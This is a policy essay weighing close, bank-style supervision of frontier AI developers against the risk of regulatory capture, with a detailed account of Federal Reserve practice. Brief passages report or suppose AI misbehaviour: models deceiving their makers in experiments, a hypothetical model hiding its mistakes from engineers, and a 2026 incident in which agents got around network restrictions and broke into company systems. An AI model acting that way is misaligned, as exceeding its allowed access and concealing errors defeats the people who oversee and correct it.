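# Close supervision of frontier AI developers and the risk of regulatory capture

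## What close supervision and regulatory capture mean

Supervision is regulation by officials who have standing access to a firm's non-public information and discretion over how to act on it. Financial authorities supervise the largest banks this way. Some researchers now propose the same treatment for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The usual objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to put the interests of the firms it oversees ahead of the public's. Officials who spend years close to one company seem especially vulnerable.

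### Rules, approvals and supervision

A government that wants to control a dangerous activity can set fixed rules, such as speed limits, and punish anyone who breaks them. Such rules are cheap to run and everybody knows in advance what they require, but the government has to know the right rule before the danger appears. In AI that has proved hard. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed it that September. In the same month, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it computes for longer after a user asks a question. The much smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly would have fallen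 below the bill's threshold, which measured only training and not the computation used to answer questions.

Another approach is to require approval before release, as regulators do for new medicines. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this suits medicines because their development is slow and changes little from year to year, and because a drug company's later actions rarely make a pill that has already shipped more dangerous. They think AI developers are closer to banks, where a failure in internal processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards on models already in use, and some of the worst failures, such as a rival state stealing a research secret or an insider sabotaging the company's safety systems, could happen without a product launch. A check required only for public release would also miss internal deployment, which is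 a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release.

Supervision applies to the company and continues for as long as the company carries out the dangerous activity. In practice governments mix the approaches, and a supervised bank still has to obey fixed rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover companies instead of models or uses, but they do not call for supervision. They leave open whether the duties should stop at disclosure or go as far as the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

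### Access and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills argues for going further. He defines supervision as officials having the power both to gather information and to decide for themselves what to do about it. For example, a food inspector has both powers if they may open any refrigerator in a restaurant and choose whether to speak informally to the chef or close the kitchen.

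Access would let officials read an AI company's internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data when something looks odd, without first opening a formal investigation. Discretion would let them choose between informal advice, a demand for changes, a delayed launch and formal enforcement, depending on what they found. Each power is of little use without the other, because officials need access to find problems and discretion to act on them.

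Wills also thinks the combination gives a company a reason to be open with its supervisor, because it can hope for more lenient treatment in return. This is probably true, but a supervisor who depends on a company's openness also has a reason to keep the company content. Wills accepts that supervisors can become too deferential, particularly where the industry pays far better than the government does. The other drawbacks he lists are arbitrary decisions, uncertainty for firms about how to comply, officials who block useful inventions, and a new target for hackers in the information the supervisor stores.

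Because of those costs, he treats supervision as a last resort. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow it only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions, though capture most directly threatens the last.

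### A handful of companies, and what only they know

Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten companies in the United States in 2025 that such a regime would cover. Wills names four as examples: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Perhaps three to six would meet a stricter test that includes only companies working where catastrophic risks already seem possible. These numbers are all small, and they differ mainly because "frontier" has no agreed definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer, as an illustration, a legal threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research and development. Changing that threshold would change the count.

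Frontier AI developers know much more about their own risks than their regulators do, a gap called information asymmetry. Their staff work with a new model before outsiders have heard of it. They also see how the company uses its own AI tools and whether managers have quietly dropped an internal safety check, which no test of the finished model would reveal. Most of the people best able to interpret this information also work for the developers, at salaries that government agencies struggle to match.

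Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the public currently relies on the large developers themselves to find out what their systems can do and what might go wrong. They concede that this may be disturbing, but they expect it to continue for the foreseeable future, even with strong regulation and many more independent testers. The law can make this worse if a company's legal duties begin only once it discovers a dangerous property in a model, because the company then has a good reason not to look for one.

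Access cannot fix everything, however, because developers do not fully understand their own models. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether models that deceive their makers in experiments would do so in ordinary use. A supervisor who saw everything a developer sees would not know the answer either. Knowing as much as the developer is therefore not enough for a regulator to understand the risk, though it is probably necessary.

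### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture usually starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry as a rule acquires the regulation it lives under, and that this regulation works "primarily for its benefit". Apart from money, an industry most wants the state to protect it from new rivals. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Another of his examples is the truck weight limits of the 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

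Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why the public puts up with this, according to a 2021 essay in ProMarket, the online magazine of Chicago's Stigler Center. Lobbying takes organisation, and a small group of producers organises more easily than a mass of consumers who each lose a little.

Stigler's name is now synonymous with regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not appear in his article. His claim that capture happens "as a rule" has held up less well. A fifty-year reassessment, also in ProMarket, lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

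*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses a more demanding definition, under which capture occurs when an industry, through its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore state what the public interest was, specifically enough that the statement could be proved wrong. They should also show that policy moved away from it and that the industry deliberately did something that plausibly caused the move. Showing that the industry benefited or had a motive is not enough.

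Carpenter and Moss apply this standard to one of the oldest pieces of evidence in the literature, an 1892 letter that later writers have repeatedly quoted as proof of capture. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, because the older such a body grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss argue that the letter proves only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

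Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. Captured regulation can also be either too strict or too lax. The airlines Stigler described wanted regulation that kept competitors out, whereas much of the capture alleged in recent decades is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive, in which firms get rules weakened or get officials to stop enforcing them. Established AI developers might likewise press a supervisor for requirements that only they can afford, or for examiners who ask very little of them.

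### Bargains and shared outlooks

Material capture works through incentives such as future jobs, money or political support. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes several routes besides outright bribery. An agency may depend on the firms it regulates for funding. Firms may support legislators, who then pressure the agency. An official may hope for a better-paid job in the industry. The movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates is known as the revolving door.

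Cultural capture does not require a bargain between regulators and industry. Kwak argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, look up to, or know socially. He imagines an agency employee meeting with a bank's lawyer. They went to the same law school, she earns several times what he does, and their children may attend the same school. These connections make the employee more likely to believe what she says about credit card fees, even though they are not evidence that she is right.

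He also tells a story from 2010, when a team setting up the new US consumer finance regulator visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the visiting team. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The speaker worked for the bank's existing regulator, which kept staff on the premises. This is only an anecdote, and the speaker may have just meant "I work in this building", but it illustrates a hazard of close supervision, which is that supervisors may come to identify with the firm they oversee.

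Kwak admits that his concept does not always satisfy the strict definition. Officials may drift toward the industry's view even if nobody in the industry planned it, and it may be impossible to tell whether they were persuaded by the industry's arguments or by their contact with it. This is a serious problem for scholars who want to prove that an agency was captured. Somebody designing a new supervisor can worry less about intent, because the public is no better protected when the drift is unplanned.

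### Why a small number of firms cuts both ways

Supervision this close costs too much per company for any government to apply it to thousands of firms, but a government could afford it for ten. Twenty officials for each developer would make an agency of two hundred. A team that follows one company can learn how that company really makes decisions. Evasion is also harder when there are few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that everyone would notice if a developer split itself into several legal entities to stay under a spending threshold.

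The small number of developers also gives each one more influence over its supervisor. Each is one of the very few places where officials can learn about the technology, and one of the few employers that would later pay them well for that knowledge. Officials on a dedicated team also deal with the same people week after week. The team gains its knowledge through this contact, but might also come to share the company's outlook.

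Olson's logic seems to support the same conclusion, though less strongly than it first appears. It contrasts organised producers with a scattered public, and compared with the public, a hundred firms are nearly as compact a group as ten. The public is also paying attention in this case. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI had developed too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and new advocacy groups are lobbying Congress for a halt. The stronger reason for concern is that the supervisor depends on a few companies for knowledge, and public attention does little to reduce that dependence.

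### From coverage to action

Supervision can protect people only if five things happen in order. The law has to cover the right companies (coverage). The supervisor has to be told about their risks (information). Somebody has to find out whether what it is told is true and complete (checking). The supervisor then has to decide what the information means (judgement) and act on it (action).

Suppose engineers at a developer use an unreleased model to write the company's security software, and a few of them notice that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. If the law covers only models on sale, it doesn't apply here. If it covers the company, officials may still learn of the problem only through a self-report, meaning any safety information the developer produces about itself, and perhaps only as one reassuring line in a long risk assessment. To check it, they would have to read the logs,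 question the engineers or rerun the tests. They would then have to judge, with no settled standard, whether the hidden mistakes are a grave warning or an ordinary bug. Finally, the agency would have to decide whether to talk to the developer, demand changes or order a halt.

Capture can occur at any of these points. Lobbying mostly affects coverage and the legal powers needed to act, while the hope of a job in the industry may make an official more lenient. A shared outlook can have an effect earlier and is harder to spot, because an official who already trusts the engineers may never ask for the logs.

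As of December 2026, the United States has voluntary commitments but no federal supervisor with binding powers over frontier developers. In September, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with Elon Musk of xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. The accord rests largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety auditors, and Trump has encouraged the industry toward "self-policing". Several bills and discussion drafts are circulating in Congress, but AP found no clear consensus on which of their ideas could become law. The European Union already has binding powers in force over developers of general-purpose AI models.

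## How the largest banks are supervised

The United States already supervises its largest banks much as Wills proposes supervising AI developers. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns a dedicated team of supervisors to each of eight banking groups whose failure could destabilize the global financial system, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. Each team monitors its bank all year and may ask for any report or data the bank produces.

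Banks also have to obey rules that fill half a dozen volumes of federal regulations. The most important rules require a bank to hold enough capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and enough liquidity, meaning cash and assets it can quickly turn into cash. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo (2026) explains why governments supervise banks in addition to setting rules. Unlike a factory's emissions, a bank's risk of failing can't be measured directly, so regulators set limits on things they can measure. Banks sometimes meet those limits while taking more risk than regulators intended.

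For example, an early version of the international capital rules required no capital to back credit lines (promises to lend on request) of up to one year, but required some for longer ones. Banks responded by writing a large share of their credit lines for just under a year. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and reported it. Outsiders also cannot tell how carefully a bank has made its loans, and a bank can move money into a new kind of lending much faster than a manufacturer can switch to a new product.

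### The team and its plan

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) describes in detail how these teams work. The researchers are economists at the New York Fed who interviewed supervisors there, and they aimed to describe the process without judging whether it succeeds. Their figures date from 2014, and some details have changed since.

The teams counted had 9 to 21 members, with an average of 13. About nine more people per firm specialised in a particular kind of risk, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash. The 2017 version of *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* gives a lower average team size of 12. A senior officer leads the team and deals with the bank's chief executive and board. Financial analysts follow the bank's earnings, capital and liquidity and talk to its chief financial officer, while other members each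 follow a line of business or the bank's governance.

These numbers leave out many of the staff who support the teams. The New York Fed's supervision group employed about 675 people at the end of 2014. Its risk departments alone had the equivalent of 262 full-time staff, of whom about 100 worked on the largest firms. Others compared banks with one another, analysed data from several of them or covered smaller firms. An agency with ten teams of twenty would need considerably more than two hundred people if it worked the same way.

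Each year, the team first assesses the biggest risks at its bank. The senior officer then writes a supervision plan that sets out what the team will examine in depth and what it will only monitor. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities and reviews them twice a year. There is usually more work than the staff can do, but the planners try to leave some time for unexpected problems. They do not show the plan to the bank, which presumably makes it harder for the bank to prepare for examinations.

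### Reports, meetings and examinations

The supervisory team spends most of the year on what the Fed calls continuous monitoring. The bank sends daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its performance, risks and internal checks, and gives the team access to its internal reporting systems. Supervisors are particularly interested in the papers that go to senior managers and the board, because these show what the people in charge knew when they made a decision. The team can't study all of this closely, so it looks mainly for changes.

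Team members also meet their counterparts at the bank regularly. Some meetings have an agenda, and others let managers talk about what they think is important. A supervisor might ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Supervisors often ask several people the same question, since conflicting answers may point to a problem.

When something looks wrong, or the team realises it does not understand part of the business, it can look more closely. One fairly informal method, which the Fed calls enhanced continuous monitoring, involves extra meetings, special requests for data and a check of some individual transactions. The team can also open a formal examination. It writes to the bank to announce the subject and request information, sets out its questions in a memo, does the work, presents its conclusions at a closing meeting and sends a written report. Managers review each stage.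 According to Eisenbach and colleagues, the work can be identical under both methods, and teams often prefer the informal one because it is quicker. The advantage of a formal examination is that managers officially set aside staff time for it.

A horizontal examination reviews one question across several firms at once. A supervisory team that knows only one bank may think that bank's way of valuing property loans is normal, but supervisors who compare six banks can see that it is unusual. They can also see when many banks have made the same bet, which may be dangerous even if each bank's share looks manageable.

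Some horizontal programmes run every year. The best known is a review of large banks' capital, which includes a stress test in which the Fed estimates how much capital each bank would have left after a hypothetical deep recession. In 2015 the review covered 31 firms, and a bank whose capital plan the Fed rejected faced limits on dividends and share buybacks. Similar reviews covered liquidity and the banks' preparations for an orderly failure.

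Much of the work of supervising the largest firms is routine. In 2014, supervisors recorded hours on these firms equivalent to 189 full-time staff. Ordinary monitoring and miscellaneous tasks, some unrelated to supervision, took up 113 of these. Horizontal programmes, which cover several firms, took 30, examinations of single firms took 25 and enhanced monitoring took 21. Eisenbach and colleagues also estimate that about half of the teams' work involves more than one firm. This is hard to reconcile with the 30 staff on horizontal programmes, unless a lot of the ordinary monitoring also serves cross-firm projects.

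### One finding, from discovery to closure

Here is an invented case. A supervisor reading a bank's monthly lending report notices rapid growth in "uncommitted" credit lines, which the bank has no legal duty to honour. The capital and liquidity charges for credit lines apply only to committed ones, and banks do not formally report the uncommitted kind to regulators. (The practice may be real. Tarullo has heard that some banks offer such lines while informally assuring customers that the money will be there.)

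The supervisor asks the head of corporate lending whether the bank would really turn these customers away, and he says it would. In a separate meeting, a member of the bank's risk staff seems less sure. The team requests fifty customer files and in twenty of them finds emails promising the money. In a crisis the bank might therefore feel obliged to pay out billions it has not planned for.

After senior officials have reviewed the evidence, the Fed issues a supervisory finding, a formal notice that a firm must correct a named weakness. The Fed has two grades of finding. A "matter requiring attention" gives the bank a reasonable period to act. A "matter requiring immediate attention" is for serious and urgent problems, including old ones the bank has neglected. The team chooses the milder grade, and the letter goes to the bank's board.

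The bank replies with a plan to count the informal promises when it calculates how much cash it might need, and to require sales staff to get approval before they make any more. The supervisors agree to the plan and check on progress in their regular meetings with the bank. After a year, the bank's internal auditors report that the work is complete. The supervisors test a new sample of files, then wait a few months to see whether the new controls last. They close the finding 17 months after they issued it.

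Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,340 matters requiring attention and 160 matters requiring immediate attention to the largest firms it supervised. By the end of that period, it had closed about half of the non-urgent findings, after an average of 1.4 years. The rest had been open for an average of 1.7 years. Banks typically have many findings open at once, so a single finding is weak evidence that supervisors are seriously worried.

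If the invented bank had been slow to fix the problem, the Fed could have made the finding an urgent one or negotiated a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement that usually covers several weaknesses and often restricts what the bank may do until it fixes them. The Fed can also use written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines, most of which it makes public. A bank that breaches a formal order may have to pay a fine, limit its growth or sell part of its business. Supervisors may start with the severe measures if a problem is serious enough, but they seldom use them. The New York Fed took only about 20 formal actions against the largest firms in those four years, along with about 20 of the most serious private agreements.

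According to Tarullo, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which has supervised national banks since the 1860s, could at first do little about a bank that broke the law except close it. Closing a bank over a minor breach would often have deprived borrowers of their source of credit, so the OCC relied on the threat of closure. Congress authorized cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and fines in 1978. An ordinary supervisory finding still has no legal force of its own, but banks usually comply, partly because they want a good rating.

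### The annual rating

Once a year, the team proposes a rating for its bank, based on everything it has learned. In 2014 the scale ran from 1 (the best) to 5. Supervisors graded risk management and financial condition separately, then used judgement to combine the grades into an overall one instead of averaging them. A committee then reviewed the proposals for all of the largest firms together, so that a 2 at one bank meant roughly the same as a 2 at another. The Fed has since given large banking groups their own rating system, with separate grades for capital, liquidity, and "governance and controls".

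A bank with a poor rating may have to pay more for deposit insurance and ask permission before it changes its directors or senior managers. It may also find it harder to get approval for a merger or a new branch. Tarullo suspects that banks fix problems much faster when they have a merger waiting for approval. If so, supervisors have more influence over a bank that wants to expand than over one that doesn't.

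### Where the supervisors sit

In the ten years before 2014, New York Fed teams spent about 90% of their hours in offices inside the banks. In 2014 the figure was about 55%, because the Fed had started moving the teams back to its own building. By then, supervisors could access the banks' computer systems remotely. The Fed also hoped the move would help supervisors share more information with each other and stay more independent of the banks.

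Other authorities have made different choices. The OCC, which supervises the national banks inside many of the same groups, has tended to station examiners permanently at the largest ones. British supervisors mostly work from their own offices and visit when they need to. The European Central Bank uses joint supervisory teams made up of its own staff and officials from the national supervisors of the countries where a bank operates. A coordinator at the central bank leads each team, and a separate group carries out on-site inspections. The joint teams probably make it harder for any one country to protect its own bank, but the agencies have to spend more time coordinating.

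All of these arrangements give supervisors access to the bank's documents and people, which matters more than where the supervisors work. Location may still make some difference. A supervisor who works in the building is more likely to hear that a senior risk manager is unhappy, but also socializes with the bank's staff every day, which could make the supervisor less willing to criticize them.

### What secrecy buys and costs

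Ratings, findings and memoranda of understanding are confidential supervisory information, which the law keeps from the public. Economists at the New York Fed acknowledge on its research blog, Liberty Street Economics, that the public often has limited information about supervision. This is partly because supervisors rely so heavily on banks' confidential information, and partly because many of the supervisors' own actions are confidential.

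Secrecy makes it easier for a bank to be frank, since it can give supervisors its loan files and trading positions without showing them to competitors. It also lets supervisors criticise a bank early. If the Fed announced that a bank had underestimated how much cash it might need, depositors might rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure the supervisors were trying to prevent.

The main drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether supervisors are doing their job. Tarullo points out that this works in the banks' favour. A bank that considers its supervisors too harsh can complain to their superiors or to a friendly member of Congress, but when supervisors are too soft, the public generally finds out only if the bank fails. Since 1991 an inspector general has had to investigate any bank failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, currently more than $50 million.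 Most of these investigations concern small banks, because governments usually rescue the large ones. The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and two others in 2023 gave the public its first real view of how supervisors had handled fairly large banks.

Secrecy also allows the heads of an agency to change policy quietly. They can tell staff to go easier on banks, or demand more proof before any enforcement, without the public consultation required to change the written rules. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation". But he doubts that publishing more would help much. Supervisors often fail because they miss a problem, which then will not appear in their files. They might also put less in writing if they knew it would be published.

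### Whether closer supervision lowers risk

Supervisors spend more time on the banks that worry them, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with other banks would be misleading. Researchers therefore look for cases in which the amount of supervision varied for reasons unrelated to those worries.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that receive different amounts of supervision. The Fed divides the country into twelve districts, and supervisors in each district give extra attention to the largest banks there. A bank near the top of the list in one district may therefore get more of the supervisors' time than a bank of the same size that ranks lower in another. The banks with more supervision had safer loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. This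 is encouraging, because critics of supervision often assume that it makes banks safer only by limiting their growth or profits. But the method depends on finding a similar bank in another district, so it can reveal little about giants such as JPMorgan, which have few peers.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a sudden drop in supervision. In 1983, the office that oversaw savings institutions (lenders that specialise in home loans) in Texas and several nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. The savings institutions in the region then took more risks and grew faster than comparable institutions unaffected by the move. The case is persuasive because the drop in supervision came from the office's move, not from any change at the institutions. However, it is forty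 years old and concerns lenders much simpler than a modern global bank.

Tarullo, who cites both studies, concludes from the wider research that supervision has made banking safer, although the results are not all consistent. Most of the researchers have ties to a banking agency, because outsiders cannot normally see the ratings. Their findings are therefore harder for independent researchers to check, though not necessarily wrong. Beyhaghi and colleagues (2026), who also used confidential data, found that examiners are stricter after a crisis and more permissive when the economy is growing. This is roughly the opposite of what one would want, since banks tend to build up bad loans in good times.

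The evidence that supervision reduces risk is fairly convincing, but whether it reduces risk enough is less clear. Three of the thirty largest American banks failed in the spring of 2023, although they seem to have complied with the capital rules and nearly all other rules for most of the preceding years.

### No stated standard of success

Tarullo argues that nobody has decided what supervisors should achieve. Congress has told them to keep banks safe and sound, but has never specified how safe. A perfectly safe bank would hold only government bonds and make no loans, so a country that wants banks to lend must accept some failures. Without a standard, critics can blame supervisors for almost any failure, and it is hard to establish what the supervisors should have done differently. The New York Fed has been aware of the problem for some time. Hirtle and Lucca (2016), in a blog post also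 titled *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, describe the bank's conference on how to define the objectives of supervision and measure its effectiveness.

In the 1960s there were few detailed rules, and supervisors in effect chose the balance between lending and safety themselves. Regulators now make that choice when they decide how much capital banks must hold. Tarullo proposes that supervisors protect the level of safety the rules are meant to achieve. They would step in when a bank obeys a rule but defeats its purpose, as with the credit lines. They would not use findings to demand more capital than the rules require or to impose their preferred management procedures. This seems sensible, though Tarullo admits that it does not tell supervisors exactly what to do. Where there is no rule, they still have to choose the balance themselves.

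Tarullo also describes how supervision can go wrong even when an agency's leaders want it to be strict. They announce a growing list of priorities, and examiners work through it carefully because their careers depend on it. This leaves less time for dangers that aren't on the list. Examiners may also issue findings about trivial matters to show that they are paying attention. A bank can then have good reason to complain about petty demands while its supervisors overlook something serious. Over the years, Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether they worry more about a future bank failure. They generally reply that a failure is unlikely, whereas the penalty for ignoring their superiors' priorities is immediate. He concedes that this was not a scientific survey. If he is right, weak supervision is not necessarily a sign of capture.

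Tarullo does not conclude that governments should abandon supervision and rely on rules alone. To get the same safety that way, they would have to raise capital requirements so far that banks would lend much less or much of their business would move to firms outside the banking rules.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's appointees have narrowed what supervisors may object to. In October 2025, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed a new definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice that would generally cover only conduct likely, if continued, to materially harm a bank's financial condition. The Fed did not join the proposal, but Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, has indicated that it follows the same standard. She wants supervisors to spend less time on banks' processes and documentation. In the invented case, the team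 would have to show that the informal promises could do the bank serious financial harm, because poor record-keeping alone would not be enough to justify an objection.

Tarullo accepts that supervisors have sometimes been too concerned with procedure, but he considers the new focus "badly misguided". A bank with a faulty risk model can look healthy until the economy weakens. By the time the harm shows in its accounts, it may be too late to correct the model.

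Under a change the Fed made to its rating system in November 2025, a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are "deficient", provided its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. In April 2026, the Fed also began to require specific approval for every horizontal examination. Tarullo thinks some limit on these examinations was reasonable, because supervisors may have used them to impose particular procedures on banks, but that the new requirement could restrict the examinations much more than that. The Fed has also published the scenarios and the model for its annual stress test, so banks can see in advance what the test will involve.

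Supervisors may also have less protection from political pressure. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, another traditionally independent agency, without showing cause. Tarullo expects the ruling to extend to the OCC and the FDIC, though probably not to the Fed. He thinks the president's appointees at the banking agencies had accepted the administration's control even before the ruling.

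The number of supervisors is falling too. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that the Fed would cut its bank supervision staff by 30%, and Tarullo writes that many experienced supervisors have already left. Even before this, staffing had not kept up with the banks' growth. The Fed's supervisory staff grew by about half between 2001 and 2022, to roughly 3,700. The combined assets of the five largest banking groups rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation.

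## How well the bank model fits a handful of AI developers

Michael Bennett, in an essay on the online forum LessWrong, finds only two industries, finance and nuclear power, that governments supervise as closely as the Fed supervises JPMorgan. He identifies five conditions the two share. The firms are complex, can game fixed reports, and can quickly become less safe, so occasional inspections miss too much. The stakes are also high enough to justify the expense of close supervision, and the firms are few enough to keep it manageable. Bennett thinks frontier AI meets all five conditions.

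He admits that this reasoning has a weakness. Governments may supervise an industry closely for poor reasons, such as the public's particular fear of nuclear accidents. Even if AI developers resemble banks in every way that matters, supervising banks closely may not have been a good idea.

### The five conditions

The more predictable a report is, the more easily a company can satisfy it without becoming safer. Banks have done this for decades, as with the credit lines that ran for just under a year. Beyond the large sums at stake, Bennett is unsure what makes an industry prone to gaming its rules, or whether AI has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a more specific reason to expect gaming by AI developers, though it is a prediction, while the evidence on banks comes from their past behavior. A law that applies above a certain amount of training computation has to define whether training includes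 the computation that produced artificial training data, or a run that failed halfway and had to restart. Companies would have an incentive to choose whichever definition kept them under the limit.

Frontier developers are complex in a way that limits what a supervisor can learn. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) discusses banks that use AI. A bank's traditional credit scorecard was a short list of factors with fixed weights, and an examiner could trace each factor to a document. AI models change often and behave probabilistically, and even the bank using one can't fully inspect it. A team that spent years at an AI developer would probably come to understand the organisation well, including who makes decisions and whose warnings managers ignore, but it would understand the models less well.

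The third condition is speed. Developers currently concentrate their safety tests around public releases, but Bennett expects the most serious risks to arise earlier, when a company uses its newest model for its own research. A 2026 incident supports this view. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes how AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and testing between May and July. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A yearly inspection could easily have missed all of this, but a supervisor's constant presence would not guarantee a faster response, since engineers who were there every day still took two months.

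Speed is also a problem for supervisors. Banks often take more than a year to fix what the Fed finds. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that AI capabilities advance over weeks or quarters, whereas credit booms last for years. If AI supervision moved at the same pace as the Fed's, developers might replace a model before fixing the problem a supervisor had found in it.

Bennett assumes that the stakes are at least comparable to those in finance and nuclear power. This condition has the weakest evidence. Bank failures have a long and expensive history, while the worst harms feared from AI are still forecasts, and experts disagree about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a less speculative argument. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one AI system, a successful attack on it could disrupt much of the economy, even if the model could never cause a catastrophe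 by itself.

The last condition, a small number of firms, clearly holds in the United States today. It may not hold forever.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

A bank supervisor's authority covers the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating whole AI companies in the same way, which they call entity-based regulation. Their argument rests largely on the weaknesses of two alternatives.

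One alternative is to regulate how people use AI. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have made businesses write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect important decisions, including hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might have required these documents from a small business that only advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill would have burdened a vast number of users, most of whom cannot find out whether a model is deceptive or dangerous.

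The other alternative is to regulate individual models, but this can miss dangers that arise when models are combined. Suppose a developer has one model that is very good at acting on its own but knows no dangerous biology, and a weaker model that does know some. Each might pass its own tests, yet the two could be dangerous together. Regulators would also have to decide when a small change to an existing model creates a new one. A law that covered the company could avoid that decision by requiring regular reports on dangerous capabilities in any of the company's systems.

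These are good reasons to have the law cover companies, but weaker reasons to give officials wide discretion, since a company could file such reports under an ordinary disclosure law.

Wills makes a more direct argument for supervision, which is that it lets a government learn about an industry before writing detailed rules. Bank supervisors build up expertise that later helps their agencies make better policy, and he expects the same of AI supervisors. This is appealing when nobody knows what the right rules are. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want regulation to reduce uncertainty about AI, but they think disclosure might do some of this. The question is how much more officials would learn by asking their own questions than by reading standard reports. The bank example suggests they would learn a good deal more, since the informally promised credit lines would not have appeared in any report.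 But a supervisor's knowledge is mostly confidential, and much of it is lost when experienced staff leave.

### The cost of six teams, and of thirty

Nobody yet employs AI examiners of this kind, so any estimate of their cost depends on assumptions. Suppose each one costs $300,000 a year, including salary, benefits, office space and secure equipment. Suppose each also needs one colleague outside the team to test models, analyse data or compare companies. The Fed's bank teams rely on similar support.

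| Developers | Examiners for each | Cost of examiners per year | Cost with support staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | $18 million | $36 million |
| 6 | 20 | $36 million | $72 million |
| 30 | 10 | $90 million | $180 million |
| 30 | 20 | $180 million | $360 million |

The obvious American agency for the job is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. It was called CAISI until 2026, and its staff now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, which it carries out under agreements with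 the developers. If it stopped testing and spent its whole budget on examiners, it could hire 33, or five or six for each of six developers, with no support staff.

A bill before Congress would give the centre $20 million a year, but its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. That larger budget would pay for full teams of 20, plus support staff, for eight developers, or teams of ten for sixteen. With thirty developers, each would get about eleven people, only half of them examiners. In-depth supervision therefore becomes unaffordable on $100 million somewhere between eight and sixteen developers, or between four and eight if the government has to pay $600,000 per person to attract good candidates.

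A larger budget is possible. The United States already keeps inspectors at its 54 nuclear power plants, and financial regulators usually charge fees to the firms they oversee. A fee that covered a full team with support staff would be $12 million per developer, or 1.2% of the $1 billion in annual research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest as a threshold. But fees would make the agency depend on the developers for its income, which is one route to material capture. The benefits could easily justify the expense. Supervising six developers would cost $72 million a year and would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.72 percentage points, not counting what compliance and any delays would cost the companies.

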